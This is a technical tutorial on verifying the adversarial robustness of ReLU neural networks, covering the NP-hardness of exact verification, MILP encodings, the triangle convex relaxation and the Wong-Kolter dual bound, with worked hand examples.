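# Convex relaxations and duality bounds for verifying the adversarial robustness of neural networks

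## Robustness verification as an optimisation problem

Robustness verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network gives the same answer on every input in some region, usually a small neighbourhood of one known input. The region contains infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover it. Verifiers instead treat the task as an optimisation problem, in which they find the worst input in the region and check whether the network is right there. Solving this exactly is intractable in general, so many verifiers solve an easier problem whose answer can only err by being too pessimistic. Convex relaxation is the usual way to build the easier problem, and duality, a tool from optimisation theory, can bound its answer with little computation.

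Adversarial examples motivate robustness verification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe them as inputs almost indistinguishable from natural data that a network classifies wrongly. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Mądry and colleagues say this matters in face recognition, malware detection and the vision systems of autonomous cars.

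### Notation

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A feedforward network with n layers computes the logits by alternating a linear step with a simple nonlinear one. Starting from a₀ = x, layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  aₖ = ReLU(zₖ).

Here Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of biases, and ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaces negative entries with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last layer has no ReLU, so the logits are f(x) = zₙ. Each entry of zₖ is the pre-activation value of one neuron, and the matching entry of aₖ is that neuron's output. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that convolutional networks fit the same form if one sets the weights of the missing connections to zero.

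The input set S contains the perturbed inputs that verification must cover, usually all points within distance ε of a given input x̂. In the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, each coordinate can change independently by at most ε, so S is a box. For images, S is also restricted to valid pixel values, which leaves a smaller box.

Let c be the correct class and j a rival. The margin is f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the network is robust at x̂ if

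min over x in S of f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0  for every rival j.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in this form. With ten classes there are nine minimisations, one for each class j other than c. Since the last layer is linear, subtracting row j of Wₙ from row c, and doing the same with the biases, gives a network whose single output is the margin. We can therefore consider a network with one output without loss of generality, and write p* for its minimum over S. Some papers maximise the violation of the property instead of minimising the margin, which changes only the signs.

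### What an attack can establish

The obvious way to look for the minimum is to search for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts somewhere in S and repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) ),

where L is the classification loss, α a step size, and Π the projection that returns any point outside S to the nearest point inside it. For a box, Π just clips each coordinate.

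Every point PGD visits lies in S, so the margin there is an upper bound on p*. If that margin is zero or negative, robustness fails. If it is positive, robustness remains undecided, because the search may have stalled at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

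Such points exist, sometimes in large numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact answers for several small image classifiers and compared them with PGD's. On one network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.4, the error rate under attack was 39.22% as measured by PGD, but the true rate was 48.98%. PGD had missed an adversarial example for almost one test image in ten. The gap was far smaller at ε = 0.1, where a network of the same architecture had an error rate of 4.11% by PGD and a true error rate of 4.38%.

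Defences can also make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, none of which came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which appear to defeat iterative attacks but which a modified attack can get around.

A proof of robustness needs a bound from the other side, a number that p* cannot fall below. A computed lower bound on the margin that is positive for every rival is a certificate. Verifiers therefore work with the sandwich

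computed lower bound ≤ p* ≤ margin at any attacked point,

and when zero lies between the two outer numbers the question stays open.

### Soundness, completeness and unstable neurons

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance correctly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Sound but incomplete verifiers differ in how often they reach an answer, which depends on how tight their bounds are, that is, how close they come to p*. As Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one in practice, although giving it more time can produce more answers.

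The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, penalises unsoundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation bears the burden of proof, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas a claim of robustness has no such simple check.

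Nearly every method starts from pre-activation bounds, which are numbers l and u for each neuron such that its pre-activation value z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in S. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is stably active, and the ReLU passes z through unchanged for every input in S. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is stably inactive, and its output is always zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the bounds allow it to be active for some inputs in S and inactive for others. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, which is one reason verifiers put so much effort into computing them.

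Only unstable neurons make the problem hard. If there are none, the output is a linear function w·x + b on S, and its minimum over an ℓ∞ box is w·x̂ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so no search is needed. With q unstable neurons, there are up to 2^q on/off patterns to consider.

In trained networks, q can be much smaller than the number of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues reported an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which about 312 on average were possibly unstable at ε = 0.1. Training strongly affects q. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to improve a relaxation-based bound had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify exactly, while the one trained against PGD had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

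### Why exact verification is hard

The number of patterns grows exponentially with q, and probably no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. The argument is a reduction from 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, turn any such formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output.

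Give each of the formula's r variables an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network has to discourage values in between, and two neurons per variable do this:

ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − ½|.

This sum is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause gets one more neuron, which the output layer subtracts. For "A or B or not C" the neuron computes

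ReLU(1 − x_A − x_B − (1 − x_C)).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause's term equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let F(x) be the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. F is at most r/2, with equality only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The margin r/2 − F(x) is therefore zero somewhere in the box if the formula is satisfiable, and positive everywhere in the box if it is not. A fast, sound and complete verifier would thus give a fast way to decide 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

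Finding a violation is also in NP, because once the right on/off pattern is guessed, linear programming can find the violation in polynomial time. The first published proof of NP-completeness appeared with the verifier Reluplex in 2017, but it had gaps in both the NP-hardness and NP-membership arguments. Sälzer and Lange found, for instance, that the component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. They repaired the proof, confirming that the problem is NP-complete.

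Restricting the problem rarely makes verification easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any region that contains an open set, so shrinking ε does not make the problem easier in the worst case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains hard for networks four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights either. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) built a variant of the 3-SAT network whose maximum equals one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. On hard instances, the gap between the two possible answers grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so small random noise on every weight does not close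 it.

The most relevant result for relaxations is from *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, where Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network's output within any multiplicative factor. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. All of these results are worst-case, and Soltanalian states that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

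Exact methods accept the exponential worst case and try to stay away from it. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) minimises a linear function under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron, with pre-activation value z and output a, a switch δ and the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces a = z, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Letting δ take any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle relaxation, the basic convex approximation of a ReLU. Researchers have used the exact encoding to handle a network of more than 100,000 ReLUs. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers such as Reluplex treat the network and the negated property as a single logical formula over linear inequalities and search for values that make it true. Salman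 and colleagues report that Reluplex could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each with a relaxation.

### Linear programs, relaxations and weak duality

A linear program minimises a linear function over the points that satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities. These points form a flat-sided region, and if the region is bounded, the function reaches its minimum at a corner. Solvers find this minimum in polynomial time.

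The region is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The graph of a ReLU has a kink at zero, so it is not convex. Nor is the set of joint values that a network's neurons can take as x ranges over S. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Replacing a set with its hull does not change the minimum of a linear function, so in principle p* is the optimal value of a linear program over the hull of these joint values. But describing the hull for a whole network may take an enormous number of inequalities, and because the problem is NP-hard, the hull is unlikely to have a short description that is also easy to find.

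A relaxation keeps the objective but replaces the feasible set with a larger one that is easier to handle, for example by taking the convex hull of each ReLU separately. Every true configuration of the network is still feasible, so the relaxed minimum is at most p*. If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is p*. If it is negative, the minimiser may be a combination of neuron values that no input produces, so the bound does not show whether the network is robust.

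Duality gives lower bounds without solving the minimisation. Suppose the task is to minimise φ(x) over an easy set D, such as a box, subject to an awkward constraint r(x) ≤ 0. Choose a multiplier λ ≥ 0, move the constraint into the objective, and compute

q(λ) = min over x in D of φ(x) + λr(x).

At any x that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero or negative, so φ(x) + λr(x) ≤ φ(x). Minimising over all of D cannot raise the value, so q(λ) is a lower bound on the constrained minimum for every λ ≥ 0. This is called weak duality. An equality constraint works the same way with a multiplier of either sign, because its added term is zero at feasible points.

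Take the problem of minimising 2s + t with s and t between 0 and 1 and s + t ≥ 1. Its minimum is 1, at s = 0, t = 1. Writing the constraint as 1 − s − t ≤ 0 and attaching λ gives

λ + (2 − λ)s + (1 − λ)t,

and now each variable goes to 0 or 1 on its own, according to the sign of its coefficient. The choice λ = ½ yields the bound ½, λ = 1 yields 1, and λ = 3 yields 0. All three bounds are valid, and λ = 1 happens to be a best choice.

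For a linear program with a finite minimum, the best multipliers recover that minimum exactly, a property called strong duality. For a nonconvex problem, a gap may remain between the best dual bound and the true minimum. Dual bounds are useful for verification because poorly chosen multipliers make the bound looser but never unsound. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) calls its dual method "anytime" because one can stop the search for multipliers at any moment and still have a valid bound.

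### Two running examples

Two functions on the unit square, where x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, are simple enough to work through by hand. The square is an ℓ∞ input set with centre (½, ½) and ε = ½.

The first is

m(x) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which equals max(x₁, x₂): if x₁ is the larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. Bollig writes the same function as a network with three hidden neurons, two of which only carry x₂ through to the output and are stable on the square. The third has pre-activation value x₁ − x₂, which runs from l = −1 to u = 1, so it is unstable. The question for m is how large it can get. Its true maximum is 1, which it reaches wherever x₁ or x₂ equals 1.

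The second is

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ¼(x₁ − x₂),

with the same unstable neuron and the same l and u. Where x₁ ≥ x₂ it equals ¾(x₁ − x₂), and where x₁ < x₂ it equals ¼(x₂ − x₁). Neither expression is ever negative, and both vanish on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so the true minimum of g is 0.

The upper bound on m depends on how far the ReLU's output can rise above its true value under a relaxation, and the lower bound on g depends on how far it can fall below. If a network's margin is g + t for some constant t > 0, the margin is positive on the whole square, so the network is robust however small t is. But a verifier whose best lower bound on g is −b can certify this only when t > b.

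## The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Over the input set, a ReLU network is nonlinear only at its unstable neurons, so a relaxation only has to replace those. The most common relaxation replaces each one separately.

### Three inequalities for one neuron

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation value z, output y = ReLU(z) and bounds l < 0 < u. Its graph consists of two segments. One runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0), where the neuron is off, and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u), where it is on. Any convex set that contains the graph contains these three endpoints, and therefore the whole triangle between them. The triangle contains both segments, since they are two of its sides, so it is the convex hull of the graph. Each side gives one inequality:

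y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities come from the two pieces of the ReLU, and the third comes from the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together, the three also imply l ≤ z ≤ u.

Relaxing the switch δ in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle. Multiplying y ≤ uδ by −l and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) by u, then adding the results, cancels the δ terms and leaves the third inequality.

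Stable neurons need no relaxation, because y = z and y = 0 are already linear equations.

For an unstable neuron, the triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −lu/2. The upper side is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the area and the gap are both ½. Doubling both bounds doubles the gap and quadruples the area. If one bound is close to zero, the triangle is thin. For example, with l = −0.1 and u = 1, its area is 0.05 and the gap is about 0.09.

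*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses these inequalities in a complete verifier called Planet. A satisfiability solver picks on/off states for the neurons one at a time. Before each new pick, a linear-programming solver checks whether the relaxed network has any solution that fits the states picked so far. If it has none, Planet rules out every pattern of states that includes them. On 500 problems from a network that predicts vehicle collisions, the commercial solver Gurobi was too slow to be practical without the inequalities, but with them it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

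Planet still had to search, and the search time could grow sharply. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, it took under two minutes to prove that changing the non-border pixels by up to 8% could not make the network classify one image of a 3 as a 4. At 12%, it reached the four-hour time limit. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) dropped the search and used the relaxation on its own, which gives an incomplete verifier.

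### The program for a whole network

Write aₖ,ᵢ and zₖ,ᵢ for the output and pre-activation value of neuron i in layer k, and let the network's single output zₙ be the margin against one rival class. The relaxed problem is to minimise zₙ subject to

- x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ a₀,ᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε for every input coordinate i;
- zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ for every layer k from 1 to n;
- aₖ,ᵢ = zₖ,ᵢ for every stably active neuron;
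- aₖ,ᵢ = 0 for every stably inactive neuron;
- aₖ,ᵢ ≥ 0, aₖ,ᵢ ≥ zₖ,ᵢ and (uₖ,ᵢ − lₖ,ᵢ)aₖ,ᵢ ≤ uₖ,ᵢ(zₖ,ᵢ − lₖ,ᵢ) for every unstable neuron.

The unknowns are the a's and z's. The weights, biases and pre-activation bounds are fixed, so every constraint is linear and the problem is a linear program.

The neuron values that the network computes on any input in S satisfy all these constraints, so the program is a relaxation of the exact problem and its minimum is at most p*. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at x̂.

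A minimum of zero or below is inconclusive, but the a₀ part of the solution is an input in S, so we can run the network on it. If the true margin there is zero or negative, we have found a violation. If it is positive, at least one unstable neuron in the solution has an output above its true ReLU value. We can then look for tighter pre-activation bounds, or split the problem into two cases, one with that neuron off and one with it on. The old solution is infeasible in both cases, because the neuron's output is exact in each.

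Wong and Kolter point out that the same test can screen inputs after deployment. An operator can flag every input for which the program fails to prove that the predicted class is constant within distance ε. This will flag some harmless inputs, but it will also catch every input made by moving a correctly classified one across a decision boundary by at most ε.

### The two examples solved by hand

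For m, the program is to maximise x₂ + y, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, z = x₁ − x₂, and the triangle has l = −1 and u = 1. The objective increases with y, so y goes to its upper limit (z + 1)/2, and the objective becomes

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = ½ + x₁/2 + x₂/2.

This is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) also get 1.5 for the same function on the same square in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

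The solution of the program is x₁ = x₂ = 1, z = 0, y = ½. No input produces it, because a ReLU outputs 0 when its pre-activation value is 0. The pair (z, y) = (0, ½) is the midpoint of (−1, 0), which comes from the input (0, 1), and (1, 1), which comes from the input (1, 0). At the midpoint of those two inputs, (½, ½), x₂ + y would be only 1 even with y = ½. The program can combine y = ½ with x₂ = 1 because the triangle constrains y only through z, and z = 0 whenever x₁ = x₂.

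For g, the program minimises y − z/4 over the same triangle. The minimum occurs at a corner, and the values at the corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) are ¼, 0 and ¾. The program therefore returns 0, which is the true minimum of g. If a network's margin is g + t, the program certifies the network for every t > 0.

The relaxation is exact for g because minimising g pushes y down to the lower sides of the triangle, which coincide with the ReLU. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer in which every unstable neuron enters the margin with a positive weight. The relaxed margin is then a convex function of the input and equals the true margin, so the linear program finds the true minimum. A negative weight pushes y up to the third side of the triangle, which is where the relaxation introduces error.

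Baader and colleagues prove a related result for functions of a single variable. If such a function is convex and made of finitely many straight pieces, one can write it as a linear term plus ReLUs with positive weights, and the triangle relaxation then gives its exact minimum and maximum on every interval. The function g belongs to this family because it depends on the inputs only through x₁ − x₂. The function m is convex too, but it also depends on x₂ separately. Salman and colleagues found that, on trained networks, errors like the one in m can leave many robust inputs without a certificate.

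### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

We must compute l and u for every hidden neuron before we can solve the program. In the first layer, z is a linear function of the input, so its exact limits over an ℓ∞ box are w·x̂ + b ± ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). These bounds define the triangles of the first layer. For each neuron in the second layer, we then solve two subproblems, which minimise and maximise its pre-activation value subject to the constraints of the first layer. The results define the triangles of the second layer, and we continue in the same way up to the output. Each subproblem is a smaller version of the program above, with a hidden neuron's pre-activation value in place of the margin.

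Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a verifier can solve their subproblems in parallel. Salman and colleagues solved all of them exactly for small image classifiers on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. Most verifiers avoid this much computation by bounding each subproblem through its dual, without a linear-programming solver.

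Ehlers's verifier, Planet, computes the bounds in a different order. It first computes rough bounds for the whole network with interval arithmetic and builds all the triangles from them. It then minimises and maximises every node's value over the full program, rebuilds the triangles from the new bounds, and repeats until the bounds barely change. Planet also adds the constraint that the property is violated, so the resulting bounds hold only for inputs that could be counterexamples, which is enough for a verifier searching for one.

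Loose bounds in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation value m(x) − 1.2. Since m is never above 1, this neuron is always off, and the equation y = 0 describes it exactly. But the maximum of m in the linear program is 1.5, so the computed bounds are −1.2 and 0.3. The neuron then appears unstable, and the program includes a triangle of area 0.18 instead of the equation y = 0.

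Suppose the bounds on x₁ − x₂ were −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. They would still be valid, but the first triangle's upper side would be y ≤ (z + 2)/2, and the program's maximum for m would be 2. The second neuron's upper bound would rise to 0.8 and the area of its triangle to 0.48. Any later layer would start from these wider bounds. Salman and colleagues note that every round of this recursion adds some error, which can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

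### Other activation functions

The same construction works for other activation functions. The convex envelope of an activation function σ on [l, u] is the largest convex function that never exceeds σ there, and the concave envelope is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. Salman and colleagues prove that the region between the two envelopes is the convex hull of the graph of σ, up to its boundary. For an unstable ReLU, the convex envelope is the ReLU itself and the concave envelope is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), so the region is again the triangle. Ehlers also gave linear constraints for max pooling, an operation in convolutional networks that returns the largest of several values.

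Sigmoid and tanh are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) gives their envelopes explicitly. If u ≤ 0, tanh is convex on all of [l, u], so it is its own convex envelope, and its concave envelope is the straight line between the endpoints. If l ≥ 0, tanh is its own concave envelope, and the line is its convex envelope.

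When l < 0 < u, the convex envelope follows tanh from l to some point t ≤ 0 and then leaves it along a straight line to (u, tanh u). The line must be tangent to the curve at t, so t solves

1 − tanh²(t) = (tanh(u) − tanh(t))/(u − t),

where the left side is the slope of tanh at t. This equation has no closed-form solution, so a program solves it numerically for each interval. On [−1, 1], t is about −0.46 and the line has slope 0.82. If the solution lies to the left of l, the envelope is simply the line between the endpoints. The concave envelope is built in the same way from the other side. Sigmoid needs no separate derivation, because it equals ½(1 + tanh(x/2)).

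These envelopes use only the neuron's pre-activation value, whereas *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) derives concave envelopes of S-shaped activations over all of the neuron's inputs jointly.

Curved envelopes turn the linear program into a general convex one, which is harder to solve. Many verifiers therefore use one straight line above the activation and one below. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how two of them choose the lines for sigmoid and tanh. CROWN draws tangents from the ends of the interval and finds the points of contact by binary search, while DeepZ constructs its lines without one.

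Until recently, each new activation function needed its own hand-made lines, especially if the verifier was to adjust them afterwards to improve the final bound. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, published a general method, SLiR, in June 2026. It starts from any slope s and computes the offset

b(s) = max over x in [l, u] of σ(x) − sx.

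For any slope s, the line sx + b(s) then lies on or above σ throughout the interval. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a line on or below σ. Since every slope gives a valid bound, gradient descent can adjust the slopes of all neurons together to tighten the bound on the output without making it unsound.

For a smooth σ, the maximum occurs at l, at u, or at a point where the slope of σ equals s. For tanh, those points are ±artanh(√(1 − s)). With s = 0.75 on [−1, 1], they are about ±0.55. The maximum is at 0.55, so the upper line is 0.75x + 0.088.

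Functions such as GELU and Swish, which are common in language models, have no such formula. For these, SLiR first builds two piecewise-linear functions, one guaranteed to lie above σ and the other below. This step needs only a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply σ can rise or fall. SLiR then computes the offsets from the linear pieces, which is fast enough to repeat at every step of gradient descent. It also restricts the slopes to those that occur on the hull of the graph, because a line with any other slope is worse than some line with a slope in that range.

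Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, the bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN is based, on 100 MNIST images per network at ε = 8/255. SLiR's largest gains were on less common activations. With LiSHT, defined as x·tanh(x), SLiR certified 86 images and α-CROWN certified 9, while PGD found no counterexample for 95. With Mish, which α-CROWN has to break into many elementary functions, the counts were 66 and 6. With GELU, for which α-CROWN has a custom relaxation, they were 75 and 70. On a sigmoid network, both methods certified 33 images, but SLiR took about 50% longer. On a LiSHT network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, neither method certified any images at ε = 1/255, although PGD found no counterexample for 56 of the 100.

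## Dual bounds from a single backward pass

Weak duality lets a verifier bound the triangle program without a linear-programming solver, provided it can find admissible multipliers with little computation. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through the network produces them. This pass closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, so it runs on the same software and hardware.

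### Attaching the multipliers

Keep the input box as the easy set and attach a multiplier to every other constraint. The equation zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ gets a vector νₖ, whose entries can have either sign. Each unstable neuron, with pre-activation value z, output a and bounds l and u, gets three multipliers, one for each side of its triangle. None of the three may be negative:

- μ for −a ≤ 0;
- τ for z − a ≤ 0;
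- λ for (u − l)a − uz + ul ≤ 0.

The function to minimise becomes

zₙ + Σ νₖ·(zₖ − Wₖaₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ [−μa + τ(z − a) + λ((u − l)a − uz + ul)],

where the left sum runs over the layers and the right sum over the unstable neurons. The a's and z's can now take any value. If one of them has a nonzero coefficient, the minimum is −∞, which is a valid bound but a useless one. So every coefficient has to vanish, and this requirement determines most of the multipliers.

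The coefficient of zₙ is 1 + νₙ, so νₙ = −1. For the hidden layers, let ν̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀνₖ₊₁, where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix. At an unstable neuron, with ν̂ and ν standing for its entries of these vectors, the coefficients of a and z vanish when

(u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂  and  ν = uλ − τ.

These two equations do not fully determine the multipliers. Because l is negative, the term λul lowers the bound, so λ should be as small as possible. If ν̂ is positive, the smallest λ is ν̂/(u − l), with μ = τ = 0, which gives ν = ν̂·u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, λ can be 0, which leaves μ + τ = −ν̂. Setting τ = −αν̂ for any α from 0 to 1 then gives ν = αν̂.

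One could also use λ together with μ or τ at the same neuron. But (u − l) times the constraint −a ≤ 0, added to the constraint of λ, is just l ≤ z in another form, and the same sum with z − a ≤ 0 is z ≤ u. The earlier layers' constraints already imply both limits if the verifier computed l and u from those layers, so nothing is lost by leaving such combinations out. (This stops being true once branch and bound imposes limits of its own.)

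### The dual network

Stable neurons are simpler. If a neuron is stably active, ν = ν̂, and if it is stably inactive, ν = 0. The whole computation starts from νₙ = −1 and works backward, applying ν̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀνₖ₊₁ and then, for each neuron in layer k,

- ν = 0 if the neuron is stably inactive;
- ν = ν̂ if it is stably active;
- ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) if it is unstable and ν̂ is positive;
- ν = αν̂ if it is unstable and ν̂ is negative.

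The last product, ν̂₀ = W₁ᵀν₁, has one entry per input coordinate. What remains of the function is a constant and the term −ν̂₀·a₀, whose minimum over the input box is −ν̂₀·x̂ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The bound is therefore

J = −Σ νₖ·bₖ − ν̂₀·x̂ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0),

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. Each of its terms equals λul for that neuron, and it vanishes if ν is negative. If the network has no unstable neurons, the sum is empty and J is the true minimum p*.

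Only the term with ε depends on the shape of the input set. If S is a ball in the ℓp norm, ‖ν̂₀‖₁ becomes ‖ν̂₀‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual norm, which measures how much a linear function can change over a ball of radius 1. For Euclidean balls, the dual norm is also the Euclidean norm.

Wong and Kolter call the recursion a dual network because it is a network with transposed weights. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, depending on whether the neuron is off or on at the given input. The dual network does the same at stable neurons. At unstable ones, it multiplies ν̂ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the sign of ν̂, as a leaky ReLU would.

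Every α from 0 to 1 gives nonnegative μ and τ, so weak duality applies and J is a valid bound. Outside this range, μ or τ would be negative and the argument would fail. Each unstable neuron can have its own α.

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) everywhere rather than searching for good values. Positive and negative entries then get the same factor, which makes the whole pass linear.

### Both examples by hand

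The pass bounds minima, so to bound the maximum of m we run it on −m = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₂. The hidden layer has an unstable neuron with pre-activation value x₁ − x₂ and a stably active one that carries x₂. Both output weights are −1, and there are no biases. The pass gives

ν₂ = −1, ν̂₁ = (1, 1), ν₁ = (½, 1), ν̂₀ = (½, ½).

The unstable neuron's entry fell from 1 to ½ because u/(u − l) = ½. With x̂ = (½, ½), ε = ½ and l = −1, the three nonzero terms of J are each −½, so −m is at least −1.5 and m is at most 1.5, which matches the linear program's bound. Choosing different slopes α cannot improve this bound, because ν̂ is positive at the only unstable neuron and α therefore does not appear in the calculation.

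For g, the hidden layer has the same unstable neuron and two stably active ones that carry x₁ and x₂. The output weights are 1, −¼ and ¼, and the pass gives

ν̂₁ = (−1, ¼, −¼), ν₁ = (−α, ¼, −¼), ν̂₀ = (¼ − α, α − ¼).

Now −ν̂₀·x̂ is zero, the sum over unstable neurons is zero as well, and only the term with ε remains:

J = −½(|¼ − α| + |α − ¼|) = −|α − ¼|.

Wong and Kolter's default, α = ½, gives a lower bound of −¼ on g. With α = 1 the bound is −¾, and with α = ¼ it is 0, the true minimum. If a network's margin is g + t, then α = ½ certifies it for t > ¼, α = 1 for t > ¾, and α = ¼ for t > 0. All three bounds use the same triangle relaxation and take the same amount of computation.

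### Pre-activation bounds from the same pass

The recursion requires bounds l and u at every hidden neuron, and it can also compute them, because it can bound any linear function of any layer. Wong and Kolter's algorithm processes the layers in the same order as the linear programs described earlier, but it replaces each program with a dual bound. It treats each neuron as the network's output, then computes a lower bound on the neuron's value to get l and a lower bound on its negative to get −u.

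A separate pass for each neuron would be slow, but the default α makes it possible to handle a whole layer together. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − l) for the stably inactive, stably active and unstable neurons of layer k. The input coefficients of all the neurons in layer k + 1 are then the rows of

Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖ ⋯ D₁W₁.

The algorithm keeps this product and extends it by two factors at each layer. For one neuron, let c be its row, β the accumulated effect of the biases, and v the coefficient with which an earlier unstable neuron's pre-activation value enters. Its limits are

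lower: c·x̂ + β − ε‖c‖₁ + Σ l·max(−v, 0),
upper: c·x̂ + β + ε‖c‖₁ − Σ l·max(v, 0),

where l belongs to the earlier neuron and the sums run over all earlier unstable neurons.

These sums take up most of the computation. The algorithm needs the sign of every v, so it must carry forward one vector for each earlier unstable neuron and one for each input coordinate. Wong and Kolter described this as the part of their method that scales worst and considered it completely infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

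A verifier can also search for the largest ε at which J is still positive, which is a lower bound on the distance from x̂ to the nearest decision boundary. Changing ε changes every l and u, so no formula gives this ε, but Wong and Kolter found it in five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified digits, the bound was around 0.007 on a normally trained network and about 0.1 on one trained to be robust.

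### The first training result

Wong and Kolter wanted the bound mainly for training. Write J_j for the bound on the margin against rival j. The usual classification loss is log(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_c)), summed over the rivals, and it increases with every difference f_j − f_c. None of these differences can exceed −J_j on the input set, so

log(1 + Σ exp(−J_j))

is an upper limit on the loss at every perturbed input. Each J_j comes from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, including the computation of l and u, so one can differentiate this limit and minimise it by gradient descent.

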